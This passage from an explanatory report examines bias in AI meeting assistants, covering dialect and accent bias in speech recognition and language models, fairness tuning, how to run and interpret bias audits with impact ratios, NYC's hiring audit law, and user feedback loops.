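Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, give another reason to insist on measuring word errors. They tried to make recognisers treat a poorly served group's speech like a better-served group's by adding a fixed adjustment to the model's internal representation of the speech. Their best result lowered the error rate for Spanish-accented recordings from 11.96% to 11.27%, when the gap to English speakers was 8.66 points, and it used only 36 recordings. In another trial, the adjustment raised the share of men's recordings that a classifier mistook for women's from 8% to almost 100%, yet the error rate rose slightly. These results don't refute ORCA, which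 retrains part of the system instead. But a vendor that reports less "demographic information" inside its model has not yet shown that the model transcribes anyone's speech correctly.

### Tuning summarisers to cover every source

Better transcripts give a summariser better material, but how it selects from that material needs to be addressed separately. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) presents FairPO, a method intended to train models to meet Equal Coverage, the standard under which every source has the same chance of appearing in the summary. FairPO comes from the same team as the standard.

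FairPO first has a model summarise a set of documents, such as eight product reviews. A program works out which group of documents the summary covers most and which it covers least, for example negative and positive reviews. The model then writes two more summaries, one with a tenth of the documents removed from the over-covered group and one with a tenth removed from the under-covered group. The program labels the fairest of the three summaries "chosen" and the least fair "rejected", and training makes the model more likely to write summaries like the chosen one. Training gives more weight to pairs that offset an imbalance built up over many summaries.

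The table gives averages over one set of product reviews and two sets of tweets. Lower scores are fairer.

| Model | Unevenness within each summary, before and after | Tilt across all summaries, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 5.14, 4.53 | 1.30, 0.50 |
| Mistral | 5.12, 4.04 | 1.57, 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 | 5.11, 4.15 | 1.35, 0.46 |

The two columns measure different kinds of unfairness. If an assistant neglects the remote members in one meeting and the office members in the next, both summaries are uneven, but there is no overall tilt. FairPO cut the overall tilt by 62% to 73%, but the unevenness of individual summaries by only 12% to 21%. A remote worker would benefit over a year of meetings, but the summary could still leave out Danuta's objection on the day of the vote.

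Tuning did not lower the quality of the summaries. An AI judge rated each model's tuned summaries better than its originals slightly more often than the reverse for fluency, relevance and factual accuracy. Asking for fairness in the prompt did much worse. With Gemma 2, the judge rated the original summaries better by 51 percentage points for factual accuracy. AI judges are unreliable on this sort of question, so the team also asked people to compare 30 pairs of summaries for fairness. These people preferred FairPO in 18 pairs and a simpler form of tuning in nine.

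Developers would need to adapt the method carefully for meetings. It needs a label for each source, and it leaves out any group that supplies less than about a tenth of the documents. If each remark counted as a document, Danuta, who spoke for three minutes out of 60, would probably fall below that threshold. Treating each member as one source would avoid this. The method also doesn't target speaking order, so a developer might still need to summarise in stages.

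### Raters and associations that tuning leaves behind

Developers also tune language models on people's preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a "reward model" learns to predict which one they would prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If most raters like the same style of English, the finished model may favour it.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on matching texts in African American Language and mainstream American English. The models predicted human preferences about 4% less accurately for the African American Language texts, and often scored them lower than their mainstream equivalents. They also gave higher scores to mainstream replies when the user had written in African American Language. Mire and colleagues name unrepresentative preference data as one possible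 source of such bias, but they didn't compare groups of raters, so the study can't show how much a more varied group would help. Varied raters may also change little if the developer takes a majority vote, because raters who don't know a dialect would still outvote those who do.

Preference tuning removes open prejudice fairly well but is less good at removing unstated associations. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Nature, 2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave models statements with the same meaning in two dialects and compared how the models described the speaker. The models attached worse traits to speakers of African American English, even though they were more favourable when a prompt explicitly named African Americans. Training on human feedback widened the gap between open and hidden attitudes.

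*Aligned but Blind*, a 2025 paper, offers one explanation. It compared a model before and after this kind of tuning, asking it to pair "black" and "white" with pleasant and unpleasant words. An unbiased model would pair "black" with the unpleasant words half the time. The original model did so 64.1% of the time and the tuned one 91.4%, although tuning had reduced its agreement with openly racist statements. The tuned model seems to have read the two words as colours, so its safeguards against racism did not apply. When the prompts included names associated with race, the figure fell to 38.5%. The 91.4% may therefore reflect how people use colour words as much as attitudes to people.

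Dialect still affects newer models' judgments. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about short texts. When a text was in African American English, all 19 were less likely to call its tone professional, by 77 percentage points on average, and less likely to call its author hireable, by 31 points. But all 19 rated people with Black or Arab names as slightly more hireable than people with white names.

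A checker who swapped only names would therefore conclude that these models favour minority candidates. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias easiest to test for. The dialect result comes from only 15 pairs of self-introductions, each written with many dialect features, so the gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary transcript.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found much weaker effects in ten open-weight models. They measured how likely each model was to describe a tenant, neighbour or roommate with particular adjectives. African American English made negative adjectives about 17% more likely on average, which was small compared with the variation between sentences. The shifts were only modestly larger than those from changing "the person who likes red" to "the person who likes blue". Nigerian Pidgin made both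 "loud" and "quiet" more likely for a roommate, which looks more like confusion than a stereotype. The models also predicted text in both dialects poorly. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American Language makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections. Training on more text in these dialects might reduce the confusion, but it could also introduce any prejudices in that text.

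None of these studies tested the English of Polish speakers, and all of them used written text. In a meeting, the speech recogniser may tidy up a speaker's grammar before the language model receives the transcript, which would hide some of the dialect but also change what the person said.

### Training on swapped examples

A developer can try to reduce such associations by training a model to give the same answer to both versions of a text. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) did this in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. They used 2,019 pairs of tweets, and the two tweets in each pair had the same meaning, one in African American English and the other in Standard American English. They had Llama 3.1 8B rate the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, then trained it to give both tweets in a pair the rating it had originally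 given the Standard American English one.

When the tuned model rated tweets one at a time, the average gap between dialects shrank for half of the traits and grew for several others. The paper is inconsistent about which ones improved. When the model rated both tweets side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. The results cover only trait ratings, so they don't show whether tuning affected the quality of the model's other work.

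The side-by-side result is more worrying for a hiring committee because it wants its finalists compared. Comparison made the bias worse even before tuning. In DeepSeek-V3, a larger open model, the dialect effect was about 52% larger on average when the tweets appeared together. Adding an instruction to be fair sometimes worked better than tuning, but its effect varied with the wording and from run to run. A firm that needs ratings of written answers could have the assistant assess each one in a separate conversation, though this reduces only the bias that comparison adds.

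### What a buyer can do without access to training

None of these teams tested its remedy on whole meetings with several people. Swain and colleagues came closest, with two-person conversations. Shamsaie and Modarressi had six hours of recorded meetings but did not report whether ORCA improved the transcripts. A vendor that has adopted one of these methods would still need to show that it works in meetings where several people interrupt one another.

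A buyer can still choose between models, and the newest or largest isn't always the fairest. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), the comparison of nine models by Ginjala and colleagues, measured fairness by dividing the worst-served group's error rate by the best-served group's. From Whisper medium to Whisper large-v3, this ratio improved from 3.28 to 3.13 for ethnicity but worsened from 3.15 to 5.34 for accent, because the larger model inserted extra words into the transcripts of Indian-accented speakers. A firm with an office in Mumbai might do better with the smaller model.

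Switching language models could also reduce dialect bias a great deal, since the gap in who sounded professional ranged from 14.5 to 98.8 points across models. But Törnberg warns that switching won't reliably remove the bias, because all 19 models had it.

If the product accepts a list of names and special terms, the firm should enter its members' names, the finalists' names and any project titles. This could stop the transcript from turning "Danuta" into "Donna", but it won't stop "can't" from becoming "can". A long list might also cause the software to transcribe similar words as listed names. Reading the same short script aloud with the list on and off would show both effects.

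Before signing a contract, the buyer should ask the vendor for error rates by accent, dialect and gender, and for the number of speakers each rate is based on. In Veliche and colleagues' collection, 749 recordings from Middle Eastern and North African speakers came from just 17 people. The buyer should also ask whether the vendor's test recordings were conversations, and whether the vendor tuned and tested its model on the same collection.

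Those figures no longer apply once the vendor changes the model. A new average isn't enough, because the average can improve while errors rise for one group, as they did for Black speakers with Kolluri and colleagues' smaller model. The firm can keep a fixed set of recordings with correct transcripts, made with the speakers' consent, and run it through the assistant after every update. It should do the same with a few transcripts that contain a lone objection, because a new language model may summarise differently even if the speech recogniser hasn't changed. The contract should require notice of updates and, if possible, let the firm stay on the old version until it finishes testing.

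## Running a bias audit and judging what audits achieve

A bias audit is a structured test for unequal treatment or outcomes across groups. A firm that retests its assistant after every update still has to decide which test results count as a failure and who must act on them, and in an audit it makes both decisions before it sees any results.

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) count a test as an audit only if the people running it are separate from the team that built the system. They call an auditor internal if the auditor has a contract with the audited company, even when the auditor works for an outside firm, and external otherwise. Internal auditors can usually get the data, but the company often chooses and pays them. External auditors pick their own questions but often struggle to get access. A firm checking an assistant it has bought should at least give the job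 to someone other than the person who chose the product.

### Writing the plan

Danuta's company might agree on this plan before testing starts.

| Decision | The company's answer |
|---|---|
| Scope | Minutes of meetings that decide something, written by the current version of the assistant with the company's own template |
| Groups | Women and men, first- and second-language speakers, remote and office members, and combinations of these |
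| Personal data | Members volunteer it, and only the auditor holds it |
| Test meetings | 50 recent meetings from ten teams, plus scripted recordings |
| Measures | Share of each group's proposals that reach the minutes, and share credited to the right person |
| Threshold | An impact ratio below 0.8, a statistically clear gap at any ratio, or any decision recorded with a member's position missing or reversed |
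| Who sees the results | Everyone whose meetings were in the test, and the vendor |
| What must follow | A named manager fixes the fault within 30 days, or the company stops using the assistant for decisions |
| When to repeat | Every year, and after any change of model, template or type of meeting |

The last part of the threshold matters most to Danuta, because averages over 50 meetings can look fine while the minutes of one hiring decision omit the only objection.

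The auditor needs to know who belongs to which group, and some members won't want their employer to have that information. Consent to being recorded doesn't cover this, so the auditor should ask separately and accept a refusal without asking for a reason. Guessing is a poor substitute. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Meta estimates its users' race from surnames and postcodes, but an auditor can't tell from a surname who is speaking a second language. Leaving out names doesn't protect people in small teams. If Danuta is the only remote second-language woman on the hiring committee, a result for that group identifies her, so the auditor should publish only figures pooled across teams.

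The auditor lists and counts the proposals from the recording before opening the minutes, because someone who reads the minutes first will tend to look for the proposals they contain. A second person, who doesn't know which group each speaker belongs to, then marks whether the minutes include each proposal and its main reason. The auditor should also note withdrawn proposals, because a summary may reasonably leave those out. Swap tests can supplement these counts by showing whether changing only a name or pronoun alters the minutes.

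### Working out the impact ratio

The impact ratio is one group's rate of a favourable result divided by the rate of the group that does best. Suppose women and men each made 100 proposals in the test meetings, and the minutes include 60 of the women's and 80 of the men's. The women's impact ratio is

(60/100) / (80/100) = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

The men's is 1, because they are the group that did best. The women's ratio is below 0.8, the line that auditors commonly use.

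The 0.8 threshold comes from American hiring, and nothing about meetings makes it the point at which a gap starts to matter. Under the four-fifths rule, US enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination, and that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

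The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts successes or failures. If the minutes include 95% of men's proposals and 76% of women's, the ratio is 0.8 and the assistant passes. But the minutes omit 5% of men's proposals and 24% of women's, so women's proposals are omitted at nearly five times the rate of men's.

The ratio is unreliable when there are few proposals. If the minutes include six of ten proposals by women and eight of ten by men, the ratio is again 0.75, but a gap at least that large would appear more than half the time even if the assistant treated everyone alike. With 100 proposals from each group, and assuming proposals are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.62 to 0.90. The auditor can then be fairly sure that the assistant includes women's proposals less often, but not that the true ratio is below 0.8. An audit that covers many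 small groups will also tend to find some low ratios by chance, since it compares each group with whichever one happened to have the highest inclusion rate.

### How categories and missing data hide a gap

In these invented results, the assistant passes when the auditor looks at gender alone or language alone.

| Proposals in the minutes | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-language speakers | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 80 of 100 |
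| Second-language speakers | 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 70 of 100 |
| Total | 75 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 150 of 200 |

The ratio for gender is 1, and the ratio for second-language speakers is 70/80, or 0.88. But the minutes include 60% of proposals by second-language women, such as Danuta, and 90% of those by first-language women, a ratio of 0.67. Comparing gender and language separately hides the size of this gap.

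Auditors may also leave out small groups. New York City's hiring audit law, Local Law 144, lets them omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Gerchick and colleagues found that this often removed the results for Native Hawaiian and American Indian applicants. Under the same rule, a person who made three of 200 proposals could be left out of an audit of meeting minutes.

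People who decline to give their details cause a different problem. Suppose the minutes include 80 of 100 proposals by men and 70 of 100 by women, a ratio of 0.88, and another 20 proposals come from people who did not state their gender. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far such missing data could shift a group's rate by assuming that all of it belongs to that group:

selected / (known + missing) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + missing) / (known + missing)

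The women's rate could be between 58% (70/120) and 75% (90/120). With the men's rate held at 80%, the impact ratio could be between 0.73 and 0.94.

An auditor of minutes can narrow this range, because the auditor knows which of the 20 proposals the minutes include. If they include 15, the worst case for women is that women made the five omitted proposals and men made the other 15. The rates would then be 70/105 for women and 95/115 for men, a ratio of 0.81. This is why Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting results for people whose details are unknown.

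### Acting on the results

Audits often lead to no action beyond the report. Groves (2024), in *Code & conduct*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, warns that developers don't necessarily respond to an audit by reducing harm, withdrawing the product or compensating anyone. Governments also have difficulty acting on findings. City & State (2026) reports that by April 2026 New York City had only partly carried out the State Comptroller's 2023 recommendations about the city's own use of AI.

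The plan therefore needs a named manager and a deadline. The manager might change the template, move to summarising in stages, or have a person write the minutes of decisions. If the audit finds that old minutes list a dissenter as a supporter, someone should also correct them, since fixing the software won't change them. The auditor should then retest with new meetings as well as the original ones, because a vendor that has the original recordings could tune the assistant to them.

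Members should see the audit results without relying on the vendor to publish them. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 incidents of harm involving AI to the US securities filings of the companies responsible. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Securities law requires companies to disclose only what matters to investors, and an objection missing from a customer's minutes would rarely matter to them.

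### What companies did after Gender Shades

The strongest evidence that audits change products comes from face analysis. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, a test of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They used photographs of members of parliament, with women and darker-skinned people much better represented than in earlier collections. Products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) all made the most errors on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and publicly named the companies two months later.

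Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. All three companies from the first audit had released new versions within seven months of it, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The error rates for the same group were 31.37% for Amazon and 22.50% for Kairos. The table shows the gap in error rates between the worst- and best-served groups, in percentage points.

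| Product | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Kairos | – | 22.5 |
| Amazon | – | 31.4 |

The main weakness of this comparison is that the 2017 column is blank for Amazon and Kairos. Nobody had tested them then, so they may have been improving too. Their overall error rates in 2018, 8.7% and 6.6%, were already lower than IBM's and Face++'s before the audit. The timing and the companies' own announcements are better evidence that the audit caused the repairs, since Microsoft and IBM both referred to Gender Shades when they released their updates.

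Using the same photographs twice made the results comparable, but a company could have improved on those photographs more than on others. The researchers had not given the companies the photographs, although the original paper contained enough information to rebuild the test. IBM ran its own version and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, whereas Raji and Buolamwini had measured 17%. IBM had counted only cases in which its software was more than 99% confident. A transcription vendor could similarly lower its reported error rate by leaving out passages that its software transcribed with low confidence, and many of those might be Danuta's.

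Fixing bias in one task also leaves bias in other tasks unchanged. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition programs. When these programs checked whether two photographs showed the same person, they wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, depending on the program.

Gender Shades put pressure on companies in ways that a private audit does not. It compared three rivals by name on a question with clear right answers, and the press covered it. One customer who complains about the minutes has much less influence. Several customers could come closer to that influence by running the same recordings through rival assistants, with the consent of the people recorded, and publishing the results for each named product.

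### Evidence since 2019

The face-analysis case is still the standard example. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (November 2026) uses it to show that public audits can improve products, and adds that ordinary users can find harms that audits overlook.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes two other successes. Twitter released the code for its image-cropping program and offered prizes to outsiders who found biases in it. In the Netherlands, the agency DUO gave outside auditors data and documentation about an algorithm it used for student grants. The auditors found that the algorithm discriminated, and the people affected got redress. The Dutch case is more relevant to meetings because the audit helped people the system had already harmed.

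Successes like these are easier to find than audits that nobody acted on. Birhane and colleagues tried to avoid that problem by collecting 341 academic studies published between 2018 and 2022, along with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and others. They concluded that it was fairly uncommon for an audit to lead to consequences such as a redesign, a recall or a new policy. Making audits compulsory doesn't ensure their quality. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined the yearly audits that EU law requires of large online platforms and found significant inconsistencies in their methods and results.

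The most informative later test comes from advertising. In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in how it delivered housing adverts. It agreed to compare the audience of each advert with the people eligible to see it, and to adjust its bidding when the mix of races or genders differed too much. Imana and colleagues then ran 36 pairs of identical adverts, with this system on for one advert in each pair and off for the other.

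The system worked on the measure in the settlement. Turning it on reduced the racial mismatch from above 10% in all 18 tests of race to below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. But the adverts reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02%. In four of six tests with an advert for a hair product, both groups compared saw it less than before.

Imana and colleagues call this levelling down, and a meeting assistant could do it too. If a new version included 60% of men's proposals in the minutes instead of 80%, and still included 60% of women's, women's impact ratio would rise from 0.75 to 1. An auditor should therefore report each group's rate alongside the ratio.

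The settlement also counted views instead of viewers. By that measure, showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfectly balanced. Counting how often the minutes mention women would have the same flaw, since one woman's name could account for most of the mentions.

Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, where its effects were weaker. Black users made up 60% to 65% of the hair-product advert's audience with the system off, 55% to 60% when the experimenters labelled the advert as being for jobs or credit, and about 43% to 44% when they labelled it as being for housing. This suggests that binding targets matter, though each version ran only three times. All the adverts had budgets of $20, and none was really for housing, so the effects could be larger or smaller in ordinary campaigns.

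Even these experiments measured only who saw an advert, not who got a home. The best example of an effect on people's lives is much older than AI audits. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found injuries at US mines fell after their operators had to include safety records in financial filings. Mines have an official count of injuries, but few firms count the objections left out of their minutes.

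### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the clearest test of compulsory bias audits for employers. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people have needed an independent audit of each tool, no more than a year old. They must also publish a summary with impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and tell candidates about the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio and requires no action after a bad result.

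Groves interviewed auditors and other specialists and could identify only about 20 employers that had published an audit. *Code & conduct* concludes that the law "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer. But auditors credited the law with establishing a standard test and prompting some companies to adopt wider safeguards. One interviewee saw it as a flawed first attempt that would improve later ones.

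In 2025 Gerchick and colleagues published an analysis of every audit they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The rest may not have broken the law, because employers have wide latitude to decide whether the law covers their tools.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, so an audit of sex alone would have missed them. Some may be due to chance, because an audit can include many small groups.

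The quality of the data is more worrying. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues used the formula above to test a deliberately extreme case, in which all these applicants belonged to one group, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If these applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

The law also lets an employer rely on data pooled from other companies, so a published audit may include few or none of the employer's own applicants. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applications, and at least one auditor had produced the scores with a random-number function, so that audit contained no information about the tool. The equivalent for a meeting assistant would be a vendor's certificate based on other customers' calls, or on scripted meetings unlike those of any real committee.

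It is also impossible to tell whether the audits led anyone to repair a tool. Only 13 of 25 reports from 2023 had a successor in 2024, and some successors seemed to reuse data from the same period. Reports rarely identified the tool's version. Some companies posted the new audit at the old web address, which erased the earlier figures.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city had enforced the law in its first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem when it looked at the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools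 to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department.

*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes a test call in which the helpline told the caller to complain to the employer at fault. Timko and Schmidt's company sells these audits, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement. They report that the department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The department said that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that it lacked resources. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to look for violations on its own initiative, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

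A well-run audit could still make hiring fairer. Groves, Gerchick and colleagues, and the Comptroller examined the audits and their enforcement, but none of them compared who got hired before and after the audits. There is stronger evidence that an employer could satisfy the law by publishing a poor audit result and changing nothing.

### Laws that cover meeting assistants

Local Law 144 probably doesn't cover ordinary meeting notes. According to DLA Piper, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. The law might apply if the hiring committee asked the assistant to rank the finalists and simply followed the ranking. Even then, the audit would compare how candidates of each sex and race fared, but it wouldn't check whether Danuta's objection was in the minutes.

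Illinois has a broader rule. Amendments to the state's Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, ban discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice when they use it for those decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). An assistant sold as a notetaker might fall under the ban if a manager used its summaries to decide a promotion.

The EU's AI Act has stricter duties for high-risk uses, including recruitment and staff evaluation, but they do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendments did little except delay the duties. The duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI has applied since August 2026. It would probably require an assistant that posts messages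 in a meeting to be recognisable as software, but it doesn't require anyone to test whom the assistant leaves out. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithmic and employment decision tools affect employees. None of these rules requires a firm to audit the minutes of an ordinary meeting. Other laws may apply to recording people, storing their voiceprints or holding data about their ethnicity, so a firm should get legal advice before starting an audit.

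### A trial that would test outcomes

To find out whether audits change what happens in meetings, a firm could randomly assign each meeting to either the ordinary assistant or a version that the vendor repaired after an audit. People who don't know which assistant wrote the minutes would then count how many of the women's proposals the minutes include.

Suppose the ordinary assistant records 60% of women's proposals and the firm wants to detect a rise to 70%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size. These choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula. If every proposal were independent, each arm of the trial would need

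(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² = 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01 ≈ 353 proposals by women.

Proposals from the same meeting are not independent, because they share a microphone, a chair and a place in the same transcript. With four proposals by women per meeting and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (4 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.3.

That makes 353 × 1.3 ≈ 459 proposals per arm, or about 115 meetings. Ten teams that meet weekly would hold the 230 meetings for both arms in 23 weeks.

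The number of meetings needed is sensitive to the assumptions. A correlation of 0.3 raises it to 168 per arm, and detecting a rise of only five points, from 60% to 65%, takes about 480. The trial above also tests only whether more of women's proposals are recorded, which could happen because the new version records more of everyone's. To detect a ten-point narrowing of the gap with men, the firm needs about 197 meetings per arm, assuming men make four proposals per meeting and the minutes consistently include 80% of them. Because the same teams would meet repeatedly, the firm should randomise within each team and allow for differences between teams in the analysis.

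If the assistant speaks in the meeting, the trial should also count recorded proposals per meeting. If it encourages women to make more proposals, the share that reaches the minutes could fall even as the number recorded rises.

If an assistant only writes minutes after the meeting, an easier way to compare the records is to run both versions on every recording and compare the two sets of minutes from each meeting. Randomisation is essential for testing how the minutes affect what members do next. The firm would circulate one of the two versions at random and track which proposals the group adopted, who received credit and who got the resulting tasks. Before circulating either one, a person should check both for errors that could do serious harm, such as a reversed vote.

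It is unclear whether anyone has run such a trial with a meeting assistant. Alsobay and colleagues and Córdova and colleagues randomised groups in their experiments on AI facilitators, but they compared having a facilitator with having none or a different kind. Imana and colleagues' study is closer in design because it used paired adverts to isolate a change that followed audits and a legal settlement.

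A trial that measures group decisions would need far more meetings than one that measures only the minutes. Suppose recording ten more of every 100 proposals by women leads groups to adopt only two more, raising the adoption rate from 20% to 22%. With the other assumptions unchanged, the same formula gives about 2,100 meetings per arm. Few firms could supply that many, but a vendor with thousands of consenting customers could within weeks.

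## Using feedback from meeting participants

An assistant might be audited once a year, but the people in its meetings see its mistakes every week. A user feedback loop collects their ratings, corrections or complaints and uses them to change the system. The large vendors provide buttons to collect this feedback. Danuta can click a thumbs-down under the summary that left out her objection, but later summaries will improve only if someone acts on the click or it is used in training.

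### From a click to a change

Participants can give four kinds of feedback. A rating records whether someone liked the output but not why. An edit corrects errors in the text. In a complaint, a participant describes a problem and asks someone to deal with it. In organised testing, several users look for faults together and compare what they find.

According to Microsoft, clicking a thumbs rating in Copilot, the assistant in its office software, opens a form. Microsoft receives only the rating unless the user presses "Submit", which also sends the user's request and Copilot's response. The user can agree to add files or the chat history. Microsoft says it uses these reports to fix problems and to decide which requested features to build first. Its description doesn't mention training models on them, and a separate privacy FAQ says Microsoft doesn't train Copilot's models on conversations from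 the office version. But for the consumer version, Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* (2024) announced that its models could learn from thumbs ratings pooled across users.

Google says in a privacy guide updated in October 2026 that it does not use feedback to train the models behind Workspace, its office suite. It uses ratings to track satisfaction, fix bugs and improve safety features, and may keep them for up to 18 months. Zoom says its staff may review customers' feedback and use it to improve its assistant, AI Companion. Zoom's promise not to train models on customers' audio, video or chat doesn't mention thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

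A thumbs-down from a business customer mostly just informs the vendor's product team. If enough customers complain that speakers are missing, the team might rewrite the instruction that the assistant gives its model. Danuta's click alone is unlikely to have any effect. She may not even be able to give feedback, because Zoom's feedback option appears only if the customer's administrators enable it, and Microsoft lets administrators turn its option off. A firm with no complaints on file should first check whether its feedback option was turned on.

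Correcting a meeting summary may not improve later ones. DChau (2024), in *Does Editing the Meeting Summary retrain the models?*, asked on Zoom's forum whether corrections to a summary help with future calls. A Zoom employee replied that they are "just local changes" to the text. If that is still true, Danuta could restore her objection after every meeting without making the next omission any less likely.

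The ready-made feedback categories may not fit a user's complaint. Google gives "not factually correct" as an example of the reasons users can pick. A summary that leaves out Danuta's objection might contain no false sentence, so she would have to explain the omission in the text box.

Some vendors do have a way to use customers' meetings to improve their models. According to eWeek's *Otter.ai Accused of Recording Meeting Participants Without Their Knowledge*, Otter asks users after a meeting to tick a box if they will let people review the recording to improve its training data. Otter leaves it to that user to get permission from everyone else who spoke. Recordings of Danuta's voice might be the training data the software lacks, but Colin could offer them without her knowledge.

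### Who is in a position to object

Participants can correct a meeting summary only if they can see it. By default, only the host of a Zoom meeting receives the summary, according to Northwestern University's *Zoom AI Frequently Asked Questions*, and the host can edit it before forwarding it. Microsoft Teams lets any participant edit the AI-generated notes, so Danuta can restore her objection, but a colleague can also remove it.

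A newer Teams feature makes errors harder to contest. It produces a recap without saving a transcript or recording, and Microsoft (2026) planned to release it by the end of October. Only attendees with a Copilot licence can view the recap, and the organiser can delete it. This protects privacy, but if Danuta and Colin disagree about what she said, they will have no transcript or recording to check.

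Even people with full access can miss an omission. Bea left the hiring meeting early, so a summary without the objection looks complete to her, and she might well give it a thumbs-up. A project lead interviewed by Van Nuenen and colleagues described coworkers who were "less involved" because they expected AI notes afterwards. The same notes left out assigned tasks and turned passing remarks into new ones. As a team relies more on the notes, fewer people remember enough of the meeting to correct them.

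Even members who notice bias may not report it. Houtti and colleagues cite a study in which only 2.6% of people gave someone constructive feedback about a blemish. A junior member who reports that the minutes favour the boss risks much more than awkwardness. A firm's Microsoft administrators can see the name of anyone there who submits feedback, along with most of the content they attached.

The people with the most errors may also blame themselves. In Liang and Wassink's survey of under-represented US dialects, one participant said their first thought when voice software failed was always "what am I doing wrong". At the Tucson site, where most participants were Native American, 80% said they had responded to failures by giving up on the technology, compared with 36% on the Gulf Coast. Someone who has stopped using a tool won't report its errors. But 75.5% of all participants were willing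 to give voice samples to improve the technology, so people who don't complain may still be interested in helping. The survey did not measure how often people report errors.

### How uneven reporting reverses the picture

In an invented example, a firm's minutes contain 800 statements by native speakers and 200 by speakers with an accent that the assistant handles badly. The assistant misstates 10% of the native speakers' statements and 20% of the accented speakers' statements. Native speakers report 30% of the errors in their statements, and accented speakers report 10% of the errors in theirs.

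| | Native speakers | Accented speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 800 | 200 |
| Misstated | 80 (10%) | 40 (20%) |
| Errors reported | 24 | 4 |
| Error rate according to the log | 3% | 2% |
| Still misstated once reported errors are corrected | 56 (7%) | 36 (18%) |

A manager who reads the log would conclude that the assistant serves accented speakers slightly better than native speakers, when it misstates them twice as often. The error rate in the log is each group's true error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the group reports. Accented speakers would have to report 15% of their errors for the log to show equal error rates, and 30% for it to show the true ratio.

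Correcting all 28 reported errors lowers the total in the minutes from 120 to 92, but it widens the gap between the groups from 10 percentage points to 11. A vendor that first fixes the problems customers report most would also spend most of its effort on native speakers, who filed 24 of the 28 reports.

Trends in the log can also mislead. If the accented speakers give up on reporting errors, their logged error rate falls from 2% to zero, which looks as if the problem has been fixed.

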